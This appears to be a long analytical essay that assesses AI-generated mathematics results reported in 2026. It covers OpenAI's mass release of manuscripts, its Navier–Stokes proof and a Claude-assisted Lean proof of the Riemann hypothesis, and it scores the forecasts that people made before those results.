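The ten problems in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* came from fields as far apart as group theory, coding theory and quantum complexity. An internal version of Astra found the arguments, and people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts. The model then wrote a Lean proof of each result, so we can be confident that the results are correct. But all ten are successes, and the model could have attempted 12 problems or 1,000 to get them.

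One of the ten results allows a rough comparison between models. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen recalls trying GPT-5.5 on the quantum games theorem about a month earlier and not making much progress. Astra's success suggests that the newer model was better, though OpenAI may also have given it more time or more attempts.

### The October release in numbers

Reports of the 6 October release give different totals, mainly because some count manuscripts and others count problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model produced a result on about 9.3% of them.

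A result isn't always a solution, however. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives the percentages in the middle column below, and the other figures follow from them.

| Kind of result | Number | Share of the 372 | Share of about 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| All results | 372 | 100% | 9.3% |
| Full solution | About 234 | 63% | 5.9% |
| Solution of a special case | About 100 | 27% | 2.5% |
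| Complete Lean proof | About 156 | 42% | 3.9% |
| Counterexample | 78 | 21% | 2.0% |

The model fully solved about one problem in 17. The last two rows overlap with the others because a counterexample can also be a full solution and have a Lean proof.

A single agent produced almost all the results from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). This is much simpler than FunSearch or AlphaProof, in which a separate program manages the search. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing power per result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000.

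That is the cost of a single success, not counting failures. If the model tried each problem once and each failure cost as much as a success, the whole run would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution. Even $17,000 would pay a junior researcher for only a few months, and few people settle a major open problem in that time.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and the other two depended on the construction in that one. Leech and colleagues report that 14 more had needed repairs by 10 October, which they consider normal for research mathematics. These corrections hardly change the success rate. Even if each withdrawn manuscript had been the only solution to a different problem, the share of problems solved outright would fall only from 5.9% to 5.8%.

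### Breadth, ceiling and the choice of problems

The release is very strong evidence of breadth. Xiaolei Wu, a contributor to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), looked at the group theory section and found almost all the major open problems in the field. Wu had often used ChatGPT to try to settle one of them, whether Thompson's group F is amenable, which roughly means we can take consistent averages over it. Wu had expected such results, but perhaps a year later. Other sections covered topology, number theory and computer science, and no mathematician does research in more than a few of these fields.

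The success rate is less informative about the model's ceiling. We can't tell from one run whether the model would solve the same 372 problems again. If it had a 9.3% chance of solving each problem, it would solve only about 35 of those 372 in a second run. OpenAI could measure the overlap by rerunning the model on a random sample of a few hundred problems.

The rate also depends on which problems OpenAI chose. Henry Wilton complains in the same collection of reactions that OpenAI hasn't explained its selection or given its failure rates. We can calculate an overall failure rate from the total of 4,000, but very different lists could produce the same rate. If the model solved 30% of 1,000 fairly accessible problems and 2.4% of 3,000 very hard ones, it would have 300 + 72 = 372 results. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had reported a 45% success rate in an earlier announcement. The rate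 may have dropped to 9.3% only because the second list was harder.

Leech and colleagues report that the results include 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI models. OpenAI can't have posed more than 500 of these, so the success rate on them was at least 18%. On the other problems it posed, the rate was at most about 8%. So an important problem isn't necessarily hard for the model. Famous problems have a larger literature to draw on, and OpenAI may have spent more computing power on them.

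The failures are weaker evidence against a leap in results than they first appear, because people hadn't solved those problems either. The hardest results are a better guide than the average to the most a model can do.

### The first zero-free strip

The most surprising result concerns the Riemann zeta function, which begins as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and extends to almost all complex numbers s. The places where it equals zero determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in the vertical strip where the real part of s is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that they all have real part 1/2. Mathematicians had ruled out zeros near the edges of the strip, but only in regions that get thinner higher up, never in a strip of fixed width.

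In a 199-page paper, OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Because the zeros are symmetric about the central line, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the proof removes a quarter of the original strip. The proof also covers all Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that mathematicians use to study primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. It therefore rules out Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions that had weakened many theorems about primes.

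A zero with real part β can make the standard estimate of the number of primes below x wrong by about x^β. The new result therefore limits the error to roughly x^(7/8). The number of primes below 10¹⁰⁰⁰ has 997 digits. Ignoring smaller factors, the new bound guarantees about the first 120 digits of the estimate, while the full Riemann hypothesis would guarantee nearly 500.

The result has a Lean proof. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the zeta function, so readers can easily confirm that Lean checked the right claim. Four other papers in the release cite the result, and Leech and colleagues point to follow-up work elsewhere.

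Specialists were more impressed by the result than by its methods. Tim Santens had considered such a theorem "complete science fiction". The number theorist Frank Calegari, in a digest that Leech and colleagues quote, called it "a very strong intermediate result". He wrote that nobody had imagined proving it without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. But on the result's originality, Leech and colleagues tentatively repeat a verdict of "nothing much". The paper proving the result introduces a new sieve, a technique for counting the numbers that remain after removing multiples of primes, but describes its main contribution as getting two existing methods to work together.

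So experts were wrong about which results were within reach, which is good evidence for a leap in results but weaker evidence of a new kind of idea. The strip is also a poor example of mathematics done with little computing, because OpenAI says the result didn't come from its standard procedure. Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computing. If they are right, extra computing power improved what the model could do, and it can do less with the standard amount than its best result suggests.

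### Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers

In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a procedure that would decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such procedure exists. The same question about fractions is a separate problem, since 2x = 1 has a solution in fractions but not in whole numbers. It stayed open until OpenAI's model proved that no procedure exists for fractions either.

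The obvious strategy was to use the old result to answer the new question. Suppose we had an equation, with t as one of its unknowns, that could be solved in fractions exactly when t was a whole number. By adding a copy of it for each unknown in any other equation, we could force all those unknowns to be whole numbers. A procedure for fractions would then also work for whole numbers, and no procedure for whole numbers can exist. But nobody could find such an equation.

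The model didn't find one either. Its 62-page proof translates an undecidable problem into equations about fractions, which avoids the need to pick out the whole numbers. Logicians already knew that such a translation would be enough in principle, so the achievement was making one work.

The proof relies on two other new results from the release, one of them about elliptic curves such as y² = x³ − 2. Such dependence helps explain why the release has almost twice as many manuscripts as problems. It also makes the collection more fragile than 372 separate results would be, because an error in one paper can invalidate others, as the sign error did.

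### A new code in the Unique Games proof

The best evidence of originality comes from a third result, the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Subhash Khot's conjecture is about large systems of equations such as x₁ − x₂ = 3, in which every value is a remainder after division by a prime p. If all the equations can hold at once, solving them is easy. We guess one value, use the equations to work out the others, and guess again if we reach a contradiction. If 1% of the equations are wrong, this method can fail, because a few bad equations can make many of the values we work out wrong. The conjecture is that even when some assignment satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions we can check quickly. Many results about the limits of approximation algorithms depended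 on the conjecture.

The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked on the conjecture since about 2009, spent several weeks studying OpenAI's proof with Khot, Johan Håstad and others, and with help from GPT-6 Astra. In a talk abstract in the blog collection Planet Musings (2026), she says the innovation is a new code construction, "Hadamard with a noise test". A code here is a way of writing information with enough redundancy that a few spot checks can reveal errors. She also lists two ingredients that may be useful elsewhere: a simple quadratic that behaves like a linear function, and a new bound on a probability.

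This judgment deserves more weight than most others because Moshkovitz had studied the proof closely and could name what was new. The problem is about equations and doesn't mention codes, but people in her field routinely use codes in such proofs. The model therefore seems to have built a new object of a familiar kind. Whether that object counts as a new concept in Gangloff's sense depends on whether other researchers reuse it.

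### Early reactions from specialists

Specialists could judge the importance of the results immediately because they already knew the problems, but they couldn't judge most of the proofs so quickly. The hosts of *Proofs and Prompts* asked for gut feelings and published the first of them two days after the release. Wilton cared about at least 13 of the problems but hadn't read any of the solutions in detail. He expected checking and digesting them to take months, and thought the write-ups varied wildly in quality.

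Roman Sauer could say more because he recognised one of his own techniques. He sometimes replaces a geometric space with a related object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. The technique and two papers that develop it appear in the model's solutions to two problems that he says "could not be farther apart". He calls the solutions "deeply creative". The technique came from human papers, but Sauer, who had used it for years and often in unexpected places, was stunned to see where the model had applied it.

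The physicist Matt Strassler is less enthusiastic in *Planet Musings*. He finds most of the papers so long and technical that they seem "pretty useless", and doubts that there are enough experts to turn them into something others can build on. He is mainly criticizing the writing, but the problem also affects the evidence for originality, because other mathematicians are unlikely to adopt an idea from a proof that nobody has time to read.

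The October release also can't test whether the model can pose good problems, because OpenAI gave it the questions. Nicholas Williams points out in *Proofs and Prompts* that part of a mathematician's job is working out what the good conjectures are. OpenAI's Noam Brown makes a similar point about Astra in a comment quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*, saying that it "isn't building new branches of mathematics".

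### Only a fifth were counterexamples

Gowers was relieved that the unit distance result was a disproof, because he thought a proof would probably have needed a major new idea. Only 78 of the 372 results (21%) are counterexamples, whereas we would expect most of them to be if models succeeded mainly by finding counterexamples.

Counterexamples probably make up a larger share of the full solutions, because a counterexample usually settles a conjecture completely, whereas many of the other results cover only special cases. If all 78 were full solutions, they would make up a third of the 234. Counterexamples are also prominent among the best-known results. Three of the five solved problems that Wu names in group theory and topology are conjectures that turned out to be false.

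A model can be better at finding counterexamples than at proving theorems even if counterexamples make up a small share of its results. Suppose that 400 of the 4,000 problems were false conjectures that a counterexample could settle. The model would then have succeeded on 78 of those 400, or about 20%, and on 294 of the other 3,600, or about 8%. Its success rate would be more than twice as high on the false conjectures, though counterexamples made up only about a fifth of its results. We can't calculate the real rates because nobody knows how many of the unsolved conjectures are false.

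Still, the model produced 294 results of other kinds, too many to treat as exceptions. The zero-free strip and the Unique Games proof both establish general statements, which a lucky example could not do. Either such proofs need a major new idea less often than Gowers thought, or the model can sometimes supply one. The strip fits the first explanation better because its main step combined existing methods. The new code in the Unique Games proof is some evidence for the second.

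## Judging the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs

The two most famous results of 2026 each settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each problem since 2000. OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, who had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Generations of mathematicians had worked on both problems, so a lack of human effort can't explain these successes.

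### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a moving fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (internal friction) and f is an outside force such as gravity. A second equation, ∇·u = 0, means the fluid can't be compressed. The term (u·∇)u can concentrate a flow's motion in a smaller and smaller region, while viscosity smooths the motion out. The problem is whether a flow that starts smooth can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. Real fluids are made of molecules and never reach infinite speed, so a singularity would mean that the equations had stopped describing the fluid.

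Proving any one of four statements settles the official Navier–Stokes problem. Statement A is that the flow of a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth in infinite space, and statement B is the same claim for a space that repeats. Statements C and D are that smooth flow can break down in those two settings, and a proof of either may include a smooth outside force.

### OpenAI's singularity with an outside force

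OpenAI's 166-page proof establishes C and D. It is easy to make a fluid break down if we can choose any force. We pick a velocity that becomes infinite, put it into the equation, and let the force f be whatever makes the two sides equal. But that force will usually become infinite too. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a solution in which a vortex spirals inward and stretches as it speeds up. The other terms in the equation become enormous but cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

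The vortex's energy stays finite because the fast region shrinks. For example, if the region halves in every dimension while the fluid's speed doubles, the region's volume falls to an eighth and the square of the speed quadruples, so its kinetic energy halves.

OpenAI used an unreleased model more capable than GPT-6 Astra. It gave the four statements to separate groups of agents, which could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. About 100 agents first solved an easier problem, showing in about 50 hours that a fluid without viscosity, which obeys the Euler equations, can develop a singularity. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler solution, and used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to pass the best ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took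 another 17 hours to write and check a Lean version.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars. Willison calculated in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that all 300 billion tokens OpenAI used in the wider effort would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At that price, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost about $6.5 million, more than 30,000 times OpenAI's estimate of the cost of an average result in August.

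That sum would pay 65 researchers for a year at $100,000 each. The question had been open since 1934, when Jean Leray proved that solutions exist in a generalised sense, and researchers have almost certainly spent far more money on it since then. So the proof passes the test of quality in that it went beyond what people had achieved with ample time and money. It is harder to estimate how much longer people would have needed, because two researchers had recently come close.

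### Where the strategy came from

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years building singularities out of infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved flow. Tao explains that slow variations in the fluid exponentially amplify small, rapid ones until the rapid ones take over and the next round begins. By 2023 the pair had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but only with a rough outside force. The remaining step was to make the force smooth. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's team and a rival team both relied heavily on this work.

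The rivals were Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. They had worked on related problems with Claude and Codex for almost a year, and in August they obtained a singularity for the Euler equations with a smooth force. OpenAI started its own effort on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that Buckmaster publicly questioned whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue an approach it learned about from their work, and whether their private Codex sessions had played a part. He also says that almost nobody else was pursuing the smooth-force approach.

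OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released. It gave its agents all four statements, so the model didn't have to guess that C was more promising than A. The company says anonymised data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it can't rule this out. OpenAI says the proofs differ significantly, whereas Scientific American reports that the company's Navier–Stokes method was similar to the pair's. Both descriptions could be fair if the two teams developed the same published strategy in different ways.

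The test of training data is harder to apply here than to the Erdős problems, because the suspected source is a set of private conversations, and only OpenAI could find out whether they affected the model. The suspected source for the Erdős problems was a forgotten paper that anyone could look up.

The rumour may also have helped by making a large bet look worthwhile, even though it contained no mathematics. Willison compares this with computer security, where a rumour that a bug exists can now be enough for someone to find it with AI agents.

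The September proof seems about as novel as the unit distance proof, though it had a larger budget. People had already published the central strategy, and the model completed a step they hadn't managed. The direction of the answer was also less surprising. Córdoba says nobody believed in a Navier–Stokes singularity ten years earlier, but opinion had shifted after 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo found a singularity for the Euler equations in a cylinder.

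### The stronger result in November

OpenAI's proof left open whether a fluid can break down with no outside force. Statements A and C could both have been true, because a fluid might break down under a carefully designed force but stay smooth whenever it is left alone. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved that it can break down without an outside force. Many mathematicians regard the case with no outside force as the real problem, according to *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026).

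The pair, who used AI heavily, used a different method from the layered construction. According to *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026), they used a computer to build an approximate flow that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it.

Such a flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time because each cycle is shorter than the last. Under the Navier–Stokes equations, a half-size copy moves twice as fast and takes a quarter of the time. If the first cycle takes one second, all the cycles together take 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds, and the speed doubles infinitely many times in that period.

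The second step works like a proof that x² − 2 = 0 has a solution between 1.41 and 1.42. We don't need the exact solution if we can show that x² − 2 is negative at 1.41 and positive at 1.42. Hou and Luo had used a computer in a similar way for the cylinder, and Tao calls the strategy one of the expected paths to the result. The plan is therefore less surprising than OpenAI's, though the theorem is stronger.

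### The Riemann hypothesis

OpenAI's October result had confined the important zeros of the zeta function to a strip. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, puts them all on the strip's central line, and this tightly limits the error in the standard formula for the number of primes below a given value. Below one million, for example, the formula gives about 78,628 primes, 130 more than the true number of 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error there is less than about 550, and it sets a similar limit for numbers too large for anyone to count the primes below them.

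Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a four-page note. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that there was no paper, only 17 million lines of Lean. Reading them at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. The Lean code also proves the same statement for Dirichlet L-functions, which is known as the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

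### How people checked 17 million lines

Lean can check a proof without anyone reading it, but code that passes the check may still not prove the Riemann hypothesis. It might prove a different statement that looks like the hypothesis, for instance by redefining "zeta". It might add the hypothesis, or something equivalent, as an axiom. Or it might exploit a bug in Lean.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers ruled these out within a day. Experts had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis long before there was a proof. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's library and got the same exported file. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in that file exactly matched Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the exported proof. Two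 of these checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* reports a separate check on university computers. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. A second checker went through all 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on and found no errors.

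On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original's length. Six checkers accepted it the next day. We can be more confident in this theorem than in most published ones, whose proofs only a few referees have read.

### A human rival and the test of quality

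People had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, so the proof is the strongest piece of evidence for a leap in results. That evidence would have been weaker if a person had also proved the hypothesis unaided. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, mathematicians also learned of a 940-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, written without AI, that was meant to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

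Masullo's draft does not prove the Riemann hypothesis. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, reports that about 90 people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. Many of those might have been repairable. More seriously, the whole argument depends on one step that is equivalent to the hypothesis, so Masullo would have to prove the hypothesis to complete his proof. As of 30 November, there was no valid human proof to compare with Alpöge and Claude's.

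But the winner was a specialist working with a model. The comparison shows that the two together got further than anyone had without AI, and we need to know what each contributed before we can say the same of Claude alone.

### What Alpöge chose and what Claude supplied

Alpöge gives his own account in the note, which *Re* (Borretti, 2026) quotes at length. He had planned since his student days to work on the hypothesis one day, and had tried to learn every tool that might be useful for it. He chose to combine two very different ideas that appeared together in a simpler "toy setting". One of them was already "new and shocking" and gave a very simple proof of a famous result related to the hypothesis. He may mean the version for curves over finite fields, which André Weil proved around 1940. He then guided the work to "the right situation analogous to that toy setting".

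From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". So a person chose the problem, the pair of ideas and the place to apply them, and Claude did most of what followed. In the earlier attempt, by contrast, most of the human input was encouragement.

We can think of Alpöge's choices as hints in Gowers's sense. If choosing the route was the hard part, Claude contributed what an extremely fast and knowledgeable collaborator would. But if many number theorists had already considered similar routes and given up, the hard part was finishing. I think the account is evidence that both contributed a lot, but we can't tell from it which was harder to replace. It is also one person's recollection, and Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, though he could easily have claimed more credit for himself.

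Two experiments would help. Anthropic could give the same model the problem many times without Alpöge's route. It could also have given several leading number theorists the route before the announcement, and a year to work on it without AI. Nobody can run the second experiment cleanly now, because number theorists know that the route succeeds.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort had no specialist in Alpöge's role. Staff mostly managed the search, and agents could read the literature themselves. The September proof is therefore better evidence of what a model can do without a specialist guiding it, even though the theorem is less important. But the agents cost millions of dollars and had Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers to start from.

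### What nobody has yet extracted

Experts can't judge whether an idea is new until they know what it is. On the day of the announcement, Tao wrote that the Riemann proof seemed to use the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a network of links between number theory and other parts of mathematics. That would partly explain the proof's length, because the library depends directly only on Mathlib and so has to include proofs of any published theorems it needs that Mathlib lacks.

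Rubinstein has since used Claude, Codex and Gemini to write a 265-page guide to the argument for the zeta function. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, together with two ordinary estimates. It then reduces the main inequality to 13 statements in classical language, but doesn't prove any of them outright. A reader can therefore follow why the inequality would imply the hypothesis, but still has to rely on the Lean code for a proof of the inequality.

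Other readers have made progress too. McBurnett lists a 45-page outline of the shortened proof, an interactive map, and a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola that marks the steps accepted without verification. None of these yet lets specialists trace each method in the Riemann proof to its source and identify the new step, as Alon and colleagues did for the unit distance proof.

Alpöge's account supports both sides. He calls one of the two ideas new, but he also says the main lesson is that mathematicians still lack the right concepts, and that any real difficulty is a sign that "our setup is just dumb at the moment". If so, the proof succeeded without the kind of new concept that Gangloff thinks models can't create, perhaps by using existing concepts with great skill and patience.

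Without access to the base model, outsiders can't test what reinforcement learning contributed to the proof. We also can't draw a scaling curve from OpenAI's strip result in October to the proof of the full hypothesis six weeks later, because the two results came from different companies, with different budgets and very different amounts of expert guidance.

### Is an unreadable proof a proof?

In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede object to calling such results solutions. They distinguish a logical proof, which is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, which contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, share and use elsewhere. In the past, a logical proof was usually intelligible too, because nobody could write an enormous one without understanding why the theorem was true. AI can now produce logical proofs that aren't intelligible.

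They wrote this about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which did come with a written manuscript. They accept that its Lean version provides certainty, but they think a real solution must be both correct and intelligible. To show that intelligibility alone isn't enough, they cite William Thurston's work on three-dimensional spaces, which contained major insights but proofs so incomplete that two critics feared it would block progress.

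In a later essay, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede add that a proof is special because readers can, in principle, check it without trusting anyone. I find this the weaker part of their case. Mathematicians already trust many results from other fields, as De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge, and several independent checkers are easier to trust than a tired referee.

The lack of understanding is a harder objection to answer. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading advocate of Lean, who does not dispute that the theorem is correct but says that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". In an open letter, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of mathematics' highest honours, call problem-solving a proxy for insight. The proxy was reliable while nobody could solve a famous problem without learning something deep. If a model can solve one without adding to people's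 understanding, the solution is no longer good evidence of insight.

On 3 September, before either announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that solving the Navier–Stokes problem wouldn't radically change weather forecasting, because engineers already simulate fluids well. The problem was valuable to mathematicians as a source of further advances, and he feared that a solution generated mainly by AI could spoil it for that purpose.

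In a lecture that summer, quoted by McBurnett, he also proposed a remedy, asking mathematicians to give less credit for generating a proof and more for digesting it. Digesting a proof includes explaining, refereeing, publishing and finally canonicalising it, which means finding "its right proof rather than its first proof". When Tao announced the November results, he listed them by how far they had got.

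| Result | Lean proof | What people could read on 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| Euler singularity, no outside force | Yes | A readable proof by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu |
| Navier–Stokes singularity, no outside force | Yes | A paper whose strategy was broadly clear but which needed proper writing |
| Generalised Riemann hypothesis | Yes | No written proof, only first impressions of the strategy |

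### Whether understanding belongs among the criteria

Supporters of the leap forecast can reply that experts didn't understand Move 37 at first either, and AlphaGo couldn't explain it. Nobody denied that AlphaGo had outplayed Lee Sedol, because it won the game. Lean's check of a proof plays the same role as the result of a game, and the Riemann proof has passed it.

De Toffoli and Duede would say that this treats mathematics as a game. A move in Go only has to help win the game, whereas mathematicians also want a proof to help them with the next problem. They are right about what mathematicians want, but a proof can be useful before people understand it well. According to McBurnett, the company Axiom extended the Riemann method to families of number fields within ten days, though its result still depends on three published theorems that Lean hasn't checked. If AI systems can build on one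 another's proofs, proving further theorems may not require human understanding, even if people value it for its own sake.

I would therefore leave intelligibility out of the test for a leap in results. Otherwise a system could be better than every mathematician at settling open questions and still fail because people were slow to understand its proofs. AlphaZero would have failed too, until researchers worked out how to teach some of its ideas to grandmasters.

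Judging a proof's novelty requires understanding it, because an unread proof could contain a brilliant idea or an enormous number of routine steps. Similarly, the results of their games didn't show that Deep Blue relied mostly on speed and AlphaZero on judgment. The shortened Riemann proof helps because it shows that most of the original length was unnecessary, but its 76,000 lines would still fill almost 1,300 pages at 60 lines to a page.

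Explaining mathematics is another skill on which we can compare models with people. Tao calls AI's record on exposition so far "decidedly mixed", because AI tends to dwell on trivial points and hurry past the interesting ones. The best human writers are probably still ahead. To test this, researchers could give one group of specialists a model's account of the Riemann proof and another group a mathematician's account, and see which group first proves something new with the method.

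## Scoring forecasts made before the results

The Riemann proof, however impressive, supports the leap forecast only if such a proof was more likely under that forecast than under the critics' view. To weigh an observation, we divide its probability under the leap forecast by its probability under the critics' view. We then multiply our earlier odds by this likelihood ratio to get the new odds.

### A worked update

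Suppose someone gives a leap in results a probability of 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. A model then settles a famous open problem. They think this had a 60% chance of happening if the leap forecast is right and a 10% chance if the critics are right. Multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio, 60%/10% = 6, gives 6 to 3, or a probability of 67%.

A surprising result changes the odds between two views only if it was more probable under one than the other. If its probability was 0.1 under both, the ratio of the two probabilities would be 1 and the odds would stay the same.

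All ten of OpenAI's results in August 2026 came from one model, so whatever solved one problem was available for the others, even if it was only patience and broad knowledge. The results are therefore not separate tests, and multiplying the odds by six for each one, or by about 60 million in total, would overstate the evidence. Suppose that, after one success, each further success has a probability of 0.95 under the leap forecast and 0.8 under the critics' view. The first success still multiplies the odds by six, but the other nine multiply them by only about 1.19 each, or about 4.7 together. All ten then multiply the odds by about 28, which turns odds of 1 to 3 into about 9 to 1. Even 28 is too high if OpenAI could have found ten successes to announce under either view.

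A result can also be evidence for a leap in results but provide little evidence about whether training produced it. The table splits the 25% by the source of the leap.

| Possibility | Before | Probability of the result | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leap in results, created by reinforcement learning | 10% | 0.6 | 27% |
| Leap in results, drawn from human data | 15% | 0.6 | 40% |
| No leap in results | 75% | 0.1 | 33% |

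Both kinds of leap became more likely by the same factor, so even if we were certain of a leap in results, the chance that reinforcement learning had created it would still be 40%. To change that figure, we need an observation that the two explanations predict differently, such as a base model failing 10,000 times on problems that its trained version solves.

### Forecasts about mathematics

These probabilities are invented, and people who choose them after seeing a result can adjust them to fit it, which they can't do with a forecast dated before the result.

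In 2020 the AI researcher Christian Szegedy predicted that computers would surpass humans at proving theorems by 2030. He extrapolated from chess, where they had done so in the 1990s, and Go, where they had done so in the 2010s. He recalls that mathematicians took the forecast for a joke because it rested on two data points, and he now thinks the date was conservative. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2 December 2026) described AI as superhuman at finding solutions to open problems. By that standard Szegedy's forecast came true about three years early, though the same two data points would have supported many other forecasts.

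Most other forecasts were too slow. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Tao had recently guessed 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In wave 13 of a Forecasting Research Institute survey, superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the projected date for a Riemann proof moved from the 2040s in July to about 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz points out that many users there rarely update their entries, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than the projected date.

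Events that good forecasters give a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten, so one such event doesn't discredit the forecast. We can still score it as log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher scores are worse, and a 50% forecast scores 1. The superforecasters' 10% forecast scores 3.3. Claude scores 11 because it gave a Riemann proof within a 40-day window a 0.05% chance. It also called any forecast above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

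*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports an earlier forecast from the same survey, made in November 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. If the chance were the same every year, the forecast would imply only about a 5% chance by September 2026, when OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof.

Forecasters have made similar errors before. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), when AlphaGo won, people thought machines were at least a decade away from beating the best Go players. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and subject experts in a separate forecasting tournament both underestimated AI progress on questions that resolved by mid-2025. But forecasters did much better on benchmarks. Epoch AI found that median forecasts for 2025 were about right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath,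 but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test.

Benchmark scores are probably easier to predict because they usually rise in steps that people can extrapolate. There is much less warning before an open problem is solved. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. That may well have been true, since Alpöge's own timeline of the advances behind his proof runs from 6 October to 16 November.

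Some people foresaw the Navier–Stokes result. One had been saying since January that he expected DeepMind to announce a solution by the end of the year, and he was right except about the company. In August, Scientific American reported that mathematicians had begun to name the problem as the next to be solved, although experts had earlier called it centuries out of reach. In February 2025, the writer L Rudolf L published a scenario in which DeepMind solves a Millennium problem almost entirely with AI in 2025 or 2026, with little immediate effect outside mathematics. We should be careful not to give such forecasts too much credit, since people quote the scenarios that came true and forget the rest.

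Gowers made his forecast in May 2026, in his part of the remarks by Alon and colleagues. He expected no plateau and thought AI would soon solve many problems that people would struggle to dismiss as easier than expected. He was right about the plateau and mostly right about the rest, since nobody can dismiss the Riemann hypothesis as a neglected problem. But he didn't say how many solutions would count as "many" or who would judge them. In August he still found that experts often explained such proofs away in hindsight.

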